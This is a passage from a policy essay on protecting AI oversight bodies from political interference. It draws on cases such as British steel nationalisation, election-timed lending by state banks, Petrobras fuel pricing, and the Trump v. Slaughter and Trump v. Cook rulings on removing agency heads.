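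Critics of the order could also cite the commission's origins. Congress created it because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted and regulated nuclear power and had lost public trust as a regulator. The 2025 order sets a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and directs the commission to weigh the benefits of more reactors, which brings back some of the old conflict. The AI testing center has a milder form of the same conflict because it must also defend American companies against foreign rules.

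On the same day, Trump signed a second order that let the Energy Department approve certain test reactors through its own pilot programme, without a licence from the commission. The June 2026 order on AI similarly gave the National Security Agency a central role in judging frontier models while the Commerce Department's testers continued their work. Assigning work to a second body can be sensible if that body knows more. It also lets a government avoid an overseer whose answers it dislikes without having to change the overseer's mandate.

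### Steel in Britain, 1951 to 2025

A statute gives much less protection in Britain, where a single majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal it. Successive governments moved the steel industry between public and private ownership this way for nearly forty years.

Clement Attlee's Labour government passed an act to nationalise the steel industry in 1949, and a state corporation took over the shares of some 80 companies in February 1951. The Conservatives, who had promised to undo this, won the election that October. Their 1953 act set up an agency to sell the companies back to private investors and a separate board to supervise the industry. This was fairly simple because Labour had bought the companies without merging them. They still had their own names, managers and accounts, so the agency could sell them one by one.

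The sale still took years because Labour had promised to nationalise the industry again, and investors did not want to buy shares that the next government might take from them at a price it chose. The government never found a buyer for Richard Thomas and Baldwins, one of the largest companies.

Harold Wilson's Labour government carried out the promise in 1967, after winning a comfortable majority in 1966. This time the state merged the 14 largest producers, which made about 90 percent of the country's crude steel, into a single British Steel Corporation. The merger was partly meant to create bigger and more modern works, but it also made the policy harder to reverse, because no separate companies remained to hand back. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives took office in 1979 but did not sell the corporation until December 1988, when the shares raised about £2.5 billion. The corporation's structure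 was only part of the reason for the delay. It lost nearly £1.8 billion in the year to March 1980, and no government could have sold it before closing plants and cutting more than half the workforce.

The uncertainty these reversals created probably hurt the industry, but it is hard to blame its decline on them alone. Steel companies invested heavily in the late 1950s despite the threat of renationalisation, and steelmakers in other rich countries also suffered when demand slumped after 1973. Governments could also interfere in companies they didn't own. In 1958 Harold Macmillan's Conservative government split a planned strip mill between Wales and Scotland to spread the jobs, and the private company that built the Scottish half needed persuading and a government loan.

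The industry has since partly returned to government control. In 2020 the Chinese company Jingye bought the Scunthorpe steelworks, by then the core of a smaller firm called British Steel. When Jingye prepared to close the blast furnaces in 2025, Labour ministers recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April, and it passed an act that day letting them direct how the works were run. The Conservatives did not force a vote against it. The act left the shares with Jingye, though ministers said at the time that public ownership was the likely next step.

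A government that took over an AI developer in a similar system could expect the next government to treat its work the same way. Merging the company into a national laboratory, rather than keeping it as a separate business, would make it harder for a successor to sell, but would also make it harder to repair a nationalisation that had gone badly.

### Which agencies survive

Steel is a single dramatic case, but researchers have also studied how often governments abolish public bodies. The older view was that they almost never do. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman traced 175 organisations that existed within the US government in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973.

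David Lewis reached a very different figure in 2002. He found that 62 percent of more than 400 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of that period. Much of the difference arises because Kaufman started with organisations that had already survived to 1923, while Lewis followed agencies from their creation and so counted those that were abolished early. Lewis also found that agencies were more likely to be abolished when their creators' political opponents came to power, which fits Terry Moe's account of why politicians try to protect the agencies they create.

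In a second study, published in 2004, Lewis found that agencies designed to be insulated from the president, for example by being placed outside the ordinary departments or run by a board whose members serve fixed terms, lasted longer than others. In Britain, where such protections are easier to repeal, Stephen Greasley and Chris Hanretty later found that bodies meant to make a government's promises credible were less likely to be abolished.

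These results don't prove that insulation kept the agencies alive. Congress is likely to work hardest to insulate the agencies it cares about most, and the same supporters can defend them later. Insulated agencies also tend to be established in statute, whereas many of the others began with an order or a department's decision, as the AI testing center did. Separating these influences would require comparing agencies with equally strong support but different protections, and few natural experiments allow that.

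Researchers also disagree about what counts as the death of an agency. Governments often merge an agency, move it or split up its duties, and researchers who treat such changes as continuations find far fewer deaths than those who treat them as endings. Judged by name alone, the US testing center would count as having died twice in three years, though it has stayed in NIST and kept many of its tasks. Nor does an agency's survival show that it has succeeded. The labor board has existed since 1935 but has repeatedly reversed itself, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would count as a survivor in any of these studies even if the 2025 order transformed its safety rules.

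## Decisions timed for elections

A government that leaves an overseer's staff, mandate and budget alone can still benefit from the timing of decisions. Announcing good news a month before an election, or delaying a painful decision until a month after it, may win votes even if the timing doesn't change the decision itself. The timing of any one decision usually has an innocent explanation too, so researchers look for patterns across many.

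### Separating politics from the business cycle

Suppose a state-owned bank lends more in an election year. Politicians may have told it to, but the economy may also be growing, or extra public spending before the vote may be raising the demand for loans everywhere. Economists therefore compare state-owned banks with similar private ones, in election years and in other years, so that anything affecting both kinds of bank equally cancels out. They call the method difference-in-differences. The figures in this example are invented:

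| Growth in lending | Ordinary year | Election year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned bank | 5% | 9% | +4 points |
| Private bank | 8% | 10% | +2 points |

Lending growth at the state-owned bank rose by 4 points in the election year, but it also rose by 2 points at the private bank, which no politician controls. The estimated political effect is therefore (9 − 5) − (10 − 8) = 2 points, not the full 4. Because the method compares each bank with its own ordinary years, the private bank's normally faster growth doesn't affect the estimate.

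The estimate is right only if lending at state-owned and private banks would have changed by the same amount without an election. If private banks lend less before a vote because they fear the result, state-owned banks will seem to be lending for political reasons even if their lending hasn't changed.

### Lending by state-owned banks

*Politicians and banks* (Dinç, 2005) applied this method to the largest banks in 36 countries from 1994 to 2000, counting a bank as state-owned if the government controlled at least 20 percent of it. In the 19 emerging markets, state-owned banks increased their lending in election years relative to private banks. The extra lending per election was about 11 percent of a state-owned bank's loans. Dinç found no such effect in the year before or after an election.

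The 11 percent reflects a gap in loan growth between state-owned and private banks, and in the main estimate more than half of that gap comes from slower growth at private banks. As a share of total assets, private banks' loan growth was about 3 percentage points lower in election years, while state-owned banks' was a little over 2 points higher. Dinç found no sign that private banks caught up the following year, as they should have if they had only been waiting for the election result. When Dinç controlled for the government's budget balance, the private banks' slowdown shrank to under 1 point, but the gap between the two kinds of bank stayed close to 5 points.

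The choice of banks affects the result more. When Dinç replaced banks that had dropped out of the sample, or used equal numbers of state-owned and private banks, the gap remained positive but was no longer statistically significant (p-values of 0.13 and 0.16).

Dinç found no effect in the 17 developed economies. This may be because richer democracies restrain their politicians better, or because many state-owned banks there belong to local governments, which have more reason to care about local elections than national ones.

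Englmaier and Stowasser (2014), in *Electoral cycles in savings bank lending*, studied local elections in Germany, where county politicians sit on the boards and credit committees of savings banks and usually chair them. They compared 521 savings banks with 1,214 cooperative banks, which serve similar customers in the same places but are not controlled by politicians. Counties in different states vote in different years, so even neighbouring counties can be compared. Ulm and Neu-Ulm, for example, are practically one city, but a state border divides them, and each has its own savings bank and election calendar.

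Savings banks' outstanding loans rose by about 2 percent before county elections. Since a typical loan lasts three or four years, that implies 6 to 8 percent more new lending. There was no such increase at cooperative banks, or at savings banks before state elections, in which county politicians have little at stake. A general rise in demand for credit is therefore an unlikely explanation. The increase at savings banks reached 5.6 percent in counties where a long-dominant party faced a close race. The two economists later linked this lending cycle to lower profits, and to more defaults about three years after an election.

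The size of the German effect is less certain than its existence. *Electoral Credit Supply Cycles Among German Savings Banks* puts the increase in lending at €7.6 million per bank in a local election year, while Englmaier and Stowasser estimate an average of €56.9 million. The lower figure covers only commercial loans, which may explain part of the difference.

Extra lending before an election might not change much in the real economy, since a firm could borrow early for a factory it already planned to build. Carvalho, in *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks*, therefore looked at jobs. Brazil's national development bank, BNDES, lends mostly to large firms in sectors the federal government lists as priorities, and the president can dismiss its chief executive and directors at will. Carvalho used employment records from 1995 to 2005 to compare manufacturers in states whose governors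 were allies of the president with those in other states.

Large firms in the priority sectors expanded employment by 6.6 to 10 percent in states whose governors were allied with the president, mostly between one and two years before the governor stood for re-election. The effect was concentrated in states where the governor had won the previous election narrowly. Carvalho found no comparable effect at firms outside the priority sectors or at smaller firms, which rely less on BNDES. The bank's lending to projects in the favoured states rose by about 27 percent over four years. The new jobs lasted, but firms with plants in several states grew less in the other states after the election, so the loans seem mainly to have moved jobs to states where the president's allies needed them.

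Barboza, Pessoa and colleagues (2020) are more favourable to BNDES. In *What Have We Learned About the Brazilian Development Bank?*, they reviewed 70 papers and concluded that its loans generally raise investment, employment and exports, especially when the borrowers are smaller firms. Two of the four economists work at the bank. Even if their conclusion is right, it does not contradict Carvalho's, because a loan can create jobs and still go to one state instead of another for political reasons.

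### Presidential pressure on the Federal Reserve

Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Bill Clinton's administration had 6 and Richard Nixon's had 160. Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election, so he spoke with the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, 34 times in the second half of 1971, and Burns reportedly gave in.

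A meeting does not always involve pressure, since a president may want advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore used a statistical model to look for quarters in which contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices went up by more than earlier economic conditions would predict. Drechsel also required the model to treat late 1971 as such a case. On this estimate, half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the price level by about 7 percent over the following decade. Drechsel found little sign that pressure increases output, and no change in unemployment.

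In Kydland and Prescott's model, a government can briefly lower unemployment by creating inflation that nobody expected. But the public often knows when a president pressures the Fed, and Drechsel found that such pressure raises expected inflation much more than an ordinary interest-rate cut does. That may be why the pressure doesn't bring even a brief fall in unemployment.

The model can't establish that pressure raises prices, because it assumes an initial rise to identify pressure. The data add estimates of how large the rise is and how long it lasts, and they show no benefit to growth. The results also depend heavily on Nixon and on 1971, the year he ended the dollar's convertibility into gold. Drechsel checked this by modelling 1971 as a general inflationary shock, without the data on contacts, and found only a short-lived rise in prices. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in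 the 1960s gave similar results to the original analysis. The schedules still miss pressure that presidents apply through their staff, Congress or the press.

### Petrobras and the price of fuel

Nearly every Brazilian voter notices the price that Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, charges for fuel. Under President Dilma Rousseff of the left-wing Workers' Party, the company sold fuel for years at less than the cost of importing it. It raised prices in November 2014, less than two weeks after her re-election. In 2016, under her successor, it adopted import parity, which meant charging roughly what the fuel would cost to import.

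Import parity became a problem for right-wing President Jair Bolsonaro when world oil prices rose. In February 2021 he replaced Petrobras's chief executive, Roberto Castello Branco. DW's *Petrobras CEO replaced over fuel hikes* (2021) reports that Bolsonaro had accused the company of charging too much, and that he chose Joaquim Silva e Luna, an army reserve officer, as the successor. But Silva e Luna also raised prices in March 2022, and Bolsonaro dismissed him too.

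The next chief executive, José Mauro Ferreira Coelho, started in mid-April. He raised diesel prices by 9 percent on 10 May against Bolsonaro's urging, and the energy minister immediately lost his job over it, according to Argus Media's *Bolsonaro fires another Petrobras chief executive*. Bolsonaro dismissed Coelho on 23 May, about 40 days after Coelho started. The company had refused to sell fuel at a discount, warning that discounts would cause diesel shortages, Valle (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Bolsonaro fires Petrobras CEO who warned of diesel crisis*. Bolsonaro was behind in the polls for the October election, and fuel prices had risen by more than 33 percent in a year, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Brazil's Bolsonaro fires third Petrobras chief as fuel prices soar*.

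Although dismissed, Coelho was still in office when Petrobras raised prices again in June, which Bolsonaro called a betrayal of the Brazilian people, DW reported. Coelho resigned on 20 June. The government chose Caio Paes de Andrade, an economy ministry official, to succeed him, according to BSS's *Petrobras CEO quits in fuel price standoff with Bolsonaro* (2022). Brazil's 2016 law on state companies restricts whom a government may appoint, but it did not prevent any of these dismissals.

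Petrobras cut its prices several times between July and September 2022, but world oil prices were falling, so the cuts alone are weak evidence of political timing. October provides stronger evidence. World prices had started rising again, and a private refinery in Bahia, which Petrobras had sold the year before, raised its prices, while Petrobras kept its prices unchanged through the runoff on 30 October. This is a very small version of Dinç's comparison, and it suggests a political motive. But it covers only one refinery and a few weeks, and Petrobras's next price change after the vote, in December, was a cut.

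Bolsonaro lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party, who made Jean Paul Prates, one of the party's senators, chief executive of Petrobras. In May 2023 the company dropped import parity. It would now set prices by considering what customers could get elsewhere and what the fuel was worth to the company, and would avoid passing on every movement in the world price. Lula had campaigned on such a change, so it was legitimate, and a large supplier can have commercial reasons to keep prices steady. But the new policy made political timing harder to detect, because a low price might now be either good business or a favour to the government. Under import parity, anyone could calculate how far a price was below the target.

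Lula dismissed Prates in May 2024 after a dispute over dividends and investment. The company therefore kept changing chief executives frequently under the other party, even though the next presidential election was more than two years away.

That election coincided with another surge in oil prices. Petrobras raised the price of diesel by 1 real a litre on 17 September 2026, but consumers would not pay more, according to Andrade's *Petrobras reajusta preço do diesel, mas sem impacto ao consumidor; entenda* (2026), because the government had created a subsidy of the same amount the day before. The subsidy was to last 30 days, past the first round of voting on 4 October, and Petronotícias' *SUBVENÇÃO GOVERNAMENTAL ELEITOREIRA REPRESA AUMENTO DE UM REAL POR LITRO* called it electioneering. The government extended its fuel relief before the runoff on 25 October, while Lula was trying to ease the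 cost of living, according to La República's *Brasil prorroga medidas de alivio sobre combustibles antes de la segunda vuelta* (2026).

The Rio Times' *Goldman Flags 50% Petrobras Diesel Hike Risk* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs thought Petrobras might have to raise diesel prices by 50 percent after the runoff if import aid ended, though the bank's main forecast was no change. Two days after the vote, Martínez (2026) reported in *Brazil Renews Diesel Aid for 30 More Days* that the government had renewed the subsidy for another month, at a cost of about $1.9 billion. The renewal is evidence against the simplest accusation, that the government wanted cheap diesel only until people had voted, but it does not show whether the government would have been as generous in a year without an election. Rizério (2026) reported in *Petrobras terá que reajustar diesel?* that banks still considered Petrobras's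 prices far from international levels.

The 2026 subsidy was at least easier to scrutinise than the pressure of 2022, because it had a published amount and an expiry date, and its cost fell on the public budget. When a president pressures a chief executive to hold prices down, the cost is hidden in the company's accounts.

### What the equivalent would be for an AI overseer

A government could push an AI overseer to approve a popular model shortly before an election, or to delay blocking one that millions of people use. It could withhold an alarming test report until after the vote. It could also announce a benefit early, such as an agreement with developers, and leave the unpopular details for later.

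The closest evidence from another field is *The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005), which studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years, and governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. An official who had to switch off a widely used AI model before an election would face a similar temptation to delay, because users would notice the shutdown immediately, while the harm from waiting might never occur.

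There is no solid public evidence that anyone timed an AI oversight decision for the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The strongest candidate is the order to stop publishing the US testing center's reports. But officials gave that order nearly five months before the vote, and reports on American models were already lacking before then. The White House's testing framework was still unpublished in September, which raises the same question about timing. Such secrecy can help a government before an election, but it can also help at other times.

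The timing of the White House accord with six AI companies is at most suggestive of an electoral motive. The White House and the companies signed it in September, and its first deadlines emerged about a month after the vote. That sequence fits an administration that wanted credit before the election and friction with the industry after it, but it also fits one that was negotiating the general terms before the details. The June export order is even weaker evidence of election timing, because the government had lifted it four months before the vote.

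If an AI overseer published no critical reports just before one election, that would prove little about whether it timed them for the vote. Suppose it publishes six critical reports a year at random times. The chance that none of them appears in the two months before an election is (5/6)⁶, or about 33 percent. With 12 reports a year, it is still 11 percent. The direction of the bias is also harder to predict than with banks. Politicians who use a state-owned bank to win votes generally want it to lend more, but they might gain from an AI overseer either clearing a popular model or blocking a frightening one.

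Researchers could use Britain's AI Security Institute as a comparison group, as Englmaier and Stowasser used the cooperative banks, because it tests many of the same models and does not answer to American voters. If the American center normally published within a month of the British institute but fell three months behind before each American election, the delay would be suspicious. This comparison would require many years of comparable reports from both bodies. They also sometimes work together, so pressure on one could delay the other.

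### Fixed calendars and published criteria

A fixed calendar takes the choice of date away from politicians. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its monthly jobs reports well in advance, so people would notice if the government held back a bad report before an election. The calendar doesn't protect the official responsible for the report, however. On 1 August 2025 the bureau published weak figures on schedule, and President Trump dismissed its commissioner the same day.

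An AI overseer could similarly commit to publishing its main findings on every model a set number of days after testing begins, whatever the findings are, while keeping details of attacks secret. If the deadline instead depended on when officials declared a test complete, they could keep the test open until after the vote. If it depended on when a model went on sale, the developer could choose a date that put the report after the election. Regular summaries of all the overseer's tests, finished or not, would give both officials and developers less control over the timing.

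The overseer would need to be able to act off schedule in an emergency. It could later publish the dates when it learned of the danger and when it acted. It would then at least need to explain a long delay just before an election.

Deadlines for decisions are riskier than deadlines for reports. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that medicines approved just before the US drug regulator's review deadlines later had more safety problems than other medicines, though the regulator disputed their data. An AI overseer that has not finished its tests by the deadline should therefore be able to say so instead of having to give a verdict.

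Another option is to restrict government announcements in the weeks before a general election, as British civil service rules do. This would stop ministers from advertising a flattering test result during a campaign, but it would also give them a respectable reason to delay a warning.

Published criteria also help, because outsiders can check decisions against them. If the overseer had published its threshold for blocking a model, critics could ask why one model passed in October when a similar one had failed in February. Petrobras's policy of import parity pricing served this purpose. It did not stop Bolsonaro from dismissing three chief executives, but it made his reasons fairly obvious.

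Carvalho's results also offer some support for rules over discretion. BNDES negotiated its largest loans one by one but automatically approved some smaller loans that met set conditions, and the political pattern appeared only among large firms. This evidence is weak because smaller firms also borrowed much less from the bank, so politicians had less to offer them.

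## Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

The official whom Trump dismissed over weak jobs figures in August 2025 was in the middle of a four-year term. A fixed term limits how long an official can serve, but it doesn't prevent earlier dismissal unless the law also limits the reasons for it. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss most of the people who run federal agencies at will, so Congress can now protect very few of them. In a second ruling, the court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve. The European Union's top court has enforced regulators' terms against national governments.

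### The parts of the classic design

Since the late nineteenth century, Congress has used the same few features to make agencies partly independent of the president. It usually starts with a commission of several members instead of a single head, so that no one person can change the agency's direction.

Long staggered terms limit how many members a new president can appoint. The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors with 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. If every governor served a full term, a president would fill two seats in a first term and reach a majority only towards the end of a second. At the National Labor Relations Board, one of the five terms ends each year, so a president whose party starts with two seats reaches a majority in the first year at the earliest and the third at the latest. Members often leave early, which lets a president reach a majority sooner.

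For-cause protection stops a president from emptying the seats sooner, because it rules out dismissal over a policy disagreement.

Party-balance rules limit any one party to a bare majority of seats. The minority members can argue for a compromise and, if they lose, publish a dissent that alerts people outside the commission. The law professors Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel found in 2018 that these rules do change the ideological make-up of commissions, even though presidents could in theory satisfy them by appointing like-minded members of the other party.

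A quorum is the number of members who must take part before a body can act. It keeps a small faction from deciding while the others are away. Under the common-law rule, a majority of members makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a five-member commission three must attend and two can carry a vote. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) found that, of 76 federal commissions, almost half have no quorum or voting rules in the statutes that created them. When Congress sets a quorum, it tends to require a majority of all the seats, according to The Regulatory Review's *Quorum Losses at Federal Commissions* (2026). Vacancies can then leave a commission unable to act.

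The last part protects career staff, who do most of the work. They keep their jobs when the government changes, and an agency that wants to dismiss one of them must give reasons, which the employee can challenge before a separate board.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. Trump nominated her in 2018. In March 2025 he dismissed her and the commission's other remaining Democrat, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute required inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance as grounds for dismissal, and he alleged none of these. A district court ordered her reinstatement, relying on a 1935 precedent about the same commission and the same statutory words.

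That precedent was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed his programme, in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the estate. It reasoned that the FTC exercised no part of the president's executive power, because the agency mostly helped Congress fill in the details of laws and helped courts decide cases. Congress later created many more agencies on the same pattern.

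In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices overruled what was left of that precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that nobody can execute the laws alone, so the president needs deputies, and the power they use is the president's. If the president can't dismiss them, Roberts argued, voters can't tell whom to blame for the deputies' actions or remove anyone over them. He found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress set up the first departments and treated dismissal as the president's decision. He also doubted that protected agencies escape politics, since an agency free of the president tends to depend more on Congress.

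Today's FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them under about 80 statutes. Chief Justice Roberts called all of this executive power, so the president must be able to remove FTC commissioners at will.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that stability and impartial administration are constitutional values, as responsiveness is, and that the Constitution leaves Congress and the president to balance them. She wrote that the two branches had done so for well over a century, and that Congress had given agencies great power on the understanding that no president would fully control it. She added that presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC because they named its chair and shaped its budget, and that its priorities had visibly shifted from Bush to Obama to Trump to Biden.

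That last point counters Roberts's argument, because it shows that voters always had some influence over protected commissioners. But it also supports Jamison's point that independent commissions have not kept policy steady.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, raised a concern about partisan capture, warning that presidents now control many agencies' powers at once. A company out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, he wrote, but then face a hostile rule from a second and prosecution for a new offence that a third had defined. Congress could not easily take those powers back, since a president would veto the attempt. The treatment of Anthropic in 2026 had already involved two departments, the Pentagon and Commerce, but neither is an independent agency and the ruling did not affect them.

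The Court did not define executive power. It left open the status of the Federal Reserve and specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and it did not mention lower-ranking officers, whom a department head can appoint without the Senate's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court has twice, almost a century apart, let Congress protect some of these officers from dismissal. The reasoning in *Slaughter* puts those precedents in doubt because it relies on a chain of responsibility from the lowest officer up to the president, and protecting anyone in that chain breaks it. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects further disputes over whether the affected agencies' past actions remain valid.

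### Trump v. Cook

Lisa Cook joined the Federal Reserve's board in 2022, and her current term runs to 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the federal housing regulator, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He said she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence in 2021, before she joined the board. Within half an hour President Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" On 25 August he declared her removed for cause, the first time in the Federal Reserve's 111 years that a president had tried to dismiss a governor.

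In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts wrote for a different majority, made up of himself, Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*. The government had asked to remove Cook while her lawsuit continued, and the Court refused. Its ruling gives a governor three protections:

- **Notice and a hearing.** Before dismissing a governor, the president must explain the evidence, provide a way to respond and set a deadline for the response. A written exchange is enough. A social media post linking to a news article was not.
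- **Court review.** Judges may decide whether the stated reason counts as "cause". It must show that the person is unfit for the post, and a wish for a "more congenial" replacement does not qualify. Much depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job.
- **Staying in office.** A court may keep a governor in place during the lawsuit if the challenge is likely to succeed. Otherwise a president could win simply because courts are slow.

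The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that Cook therefore keeps her seat while she sues. The Court did not decide whether she had done anything wrong, or whether conduct before taking office can ever be cause for removal. Roberts said that Trump was free to try again to remove her using the proper procedure. The protection thus depends on judges being willing to reject a pretext, and the accusation against Cook came from an official the president could dismiss.

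The Court set the Federal Reserve apart mainly because of its historical link to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose most of the directors, and presidents controlled neither bank. Alexander Hamilton had argued that the mere suspicion of political manipulation would ruin a national bank's credit. Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as the modern successor to those banks, noting that it sets its own budget and that private regional banks share in its decisions.

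### Whether an AI overseer could claim the same exception

Roberts's reasons for protecting the Federal Reserve could also apply to a body that certifies AI models as safe. He wrote that governments often prefer a quick gain to long-term growth, and that the appearance of independence matters as well as the fact. If foreign governments or customers suspect that the White House decides the results, a certificate is worth little even if the White House has not interfered. Roberts also said that the tradition of central banking need not stay "trapped in amber", and Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should benefit from it. Congress could make an AI overseer more like the Fed by giving it its own income and a partly private structure.

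The case against is much stronger, at least before the present Court. The exception rests on a particular history, and no institution of 1791 resembles a regulator of AI models. An overseer that licensed models, wrote binding rules or fined developers would be doing what the Court called executive when the FTC did it. Putting the overseer inside the Federal Reserve would probably fail too, because Roberts wrote in a footnote that the ruling does not suggest Congress could give the central bank regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. Lawfare's view that *Slaughter* rules out an independent federal AI commission seems right for any commission with enforcement power.

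A body with weaker powers has a better chance of keeping a head protected from dismissal. The Supreme Court said in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own work, and it distinguished the power to sue from powers of an "investigative and informative nature". A body that tested models and reported to Congress might therefore keep this protection. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss them.

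An AI tester of that kind could have kept publishing in June 2026, when the administration told the US testing center to stop. But it could not block a model, and it would be exposed to swings in Congress instead of the White House. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science for more than twenty years, closed in 1995 after a new Republican majority defunded it.

Congress could also leave the testing center in the Commerce Department and protect its director from dismissal, on the grounds that the director is a lower-ranking officer. The old precedents offer some support for this if the director has narrow duties and makes no policy. This would be legally risky, and the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time, would still control the center's budget and tasks.

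### What is left of the design in the United States

Fixed terms still limit how long agency heads can serve, but they no longer protect most of them from dismissal. Party-balance rules still restrict whom a president may appoint, but they do not stop a president from dismissing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two members, both Republicans. The Senate must still confirm replacements, but it has been reluctant to use that power as a defence against dismissals. The Open Markets Institute's *Congress Fails to Fight as Trump Destroys Independence of Regulatory Agencies* describes senators of both parties advancing nominees to two transport boards while members Trump had dismissed from those boards were contesting their removal.

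Quorum rules survive as well, and Congress can make them stricter. Bednar and Phillips have proposed that a commission should be able to act only while members of both main parties are in office and free to take part. Todd Phillips argued for this after the ruling in The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*. A president could still dismiss anyone, but dismissing every member of the other party would stop the commission from acting until the Senate confirmed replacements. Phillips thinks the rule would survive *Slaughter* because it protects nobody's job. He suggested adding it to the CLARITY Act, a bill on crypto markets then before the Senate. Minority members could join the discussion but not veto decisions, so the majority could still carry out the policy voters chose.

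The proposal restrains only a president who wants the commission to act, because one who wants it to do nothing could shut it down by dismissing a few members. In the first six months of Trump's second term, at least six commissions, including the one that enforces campaign-finance law, lost their quorums, many of them through dismissals. With only one member left, the labor board could not decide appeals or review disputed union elections, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group.

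The effect of requiring a bipartisan quorum for an AI overseer would depend on whether developers could release new models while the overseer lacked a quorum. If developers needed its approval before a release, a president who wanted American models on the market would have a strong reason to keep members of both parties in place. If developers could release anything that the overseer had not blocked, a president who disliked regulation could end it by dismissing the minority party's members. A bipartisan quorum therefore suits licensing much better than it suits a power to intervene after release. Even under licensing, a Senate that refused to confirm anyone could halt every release, and Congress would soon come under pressure to abolish the licence.

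The Congressional Research Service mentions a stricter option, requiring a supermajority vote, which on a party-balanced commission would need at least one vote from the minority. This would make both partisan and urgent decisions harder.

### Career staff

In October 2020 Trump created Schedule F, a category of government posts without the usual protection against dismissal. Biden abolished it within days of taking office in 2021. Trump revived it on the first day of his second term as Schedule Policy/Career, and a final rule followed in February 2026. It covers career posts that influence policy. In his *Slaughter* opinion, Gorsuch cites an official description of "tens of thousands" of additional positions, some in independent agencies. The president decides which posts move into the category. People in those posts keep their career status, and the rule forbids dismissing them for party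 loyalties, but they can no longer appeal a dismissal to an outside board.

The government argues that officials who shape policy should carry out the policy that voters chose, and that the ordinary procedure is too slow to remove those who obstruct it or do poor work. That is a fair complaint about some posts, but the agency now judges for itself whether a dismissal was political.

Protection for AI testing staff depends largely on how broadly officials interpret "policy". An engineer who measures whether a model can write malware does not make policy in any ordinary sense, but a colleague who drafts guidance for developers or recommends which findings to publish might. If such staff can lose their jobs without an appeal, they have a reason to soften an unwelcome finding before it reaches anyone who could suppress it, and outsiders would not see this happen.

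The ordinary protection was not very solid either. It depends on the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member commission that hears federal employees' appeals. In March 2025 the board lost its quorum after one member retired and Trump dismissed another, just as the administration was removing thousands of employees. It had also lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022 because the Senate was slow to confirm nominees. Bednar and Phillips point out that a federal appeals court still required employees to go through the board first, so in those years many could not get the hearing they were entitled to.

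### Protected terms in Europe

The EU, by contrast, requires its member states to keep regulators independent in several fields. Its Court of Justice has treated ending a regulator's term early as a breach, even when a government did so by reorganising the agency.

Hungary's data protection commissioner, András Jóri, began a six-year term in 2008. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won the 2010 election with enough seats to write a new constitution, and in January 2012 a new authority with a different head replaced Jóri's office. In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12), decided in April 2014, the EU Court of Justice agreed with Hungary that it was free to change its institutions, but held that it still had to let Jóri finish his term. The court reasoned that if governments could cut terms short, regulators might start obeying them to avoid being removed.

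The second case, *Ormaetxea Garai* (C-424/15), came from Spain, which merged its telecoms regulator with several others in 2013. The regulator's president and a board member lost their posts before their terms ended. The court ruled in 2016 that Spain could merge the agencies, but that a merger alone did not justify dismissing the two officials early without rules to safeguard their independence.

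Most of these officials got a remedy late or not at all. Jóri received compensation and an apology but did not get his job back, and by the time of the ruling his original term had only a few months left. The two Spaniards joined the merged regulator's board in 2017, four years after losing their posts. Slaughter got nothing, and Humphrey's heirs got only back pay. Only Cook kept the post throughout, because a court stepped in before the dismissal took effect. When an official's judgement is needed immediately, an early injunction is far more useful than a favourable ruling years later.

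The two courts also disagree about what democratic legitimacy requires. In a 2010 case about German data protection authorities, the European court accepted that regulators need such legitimacy but found that parliaments could supply it by appointing the regulators, defining their powers and requiring reports from them. Roberts would consider this insufficient, because nobody who answers to voters could dismiss the regulators.

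European AI overseers don't necessarily have the same protection. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but it does not set fixed terms for their leaders or list the grounds for dismissing them. The head of the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has no such protection.

### Whether legal protection produces independence

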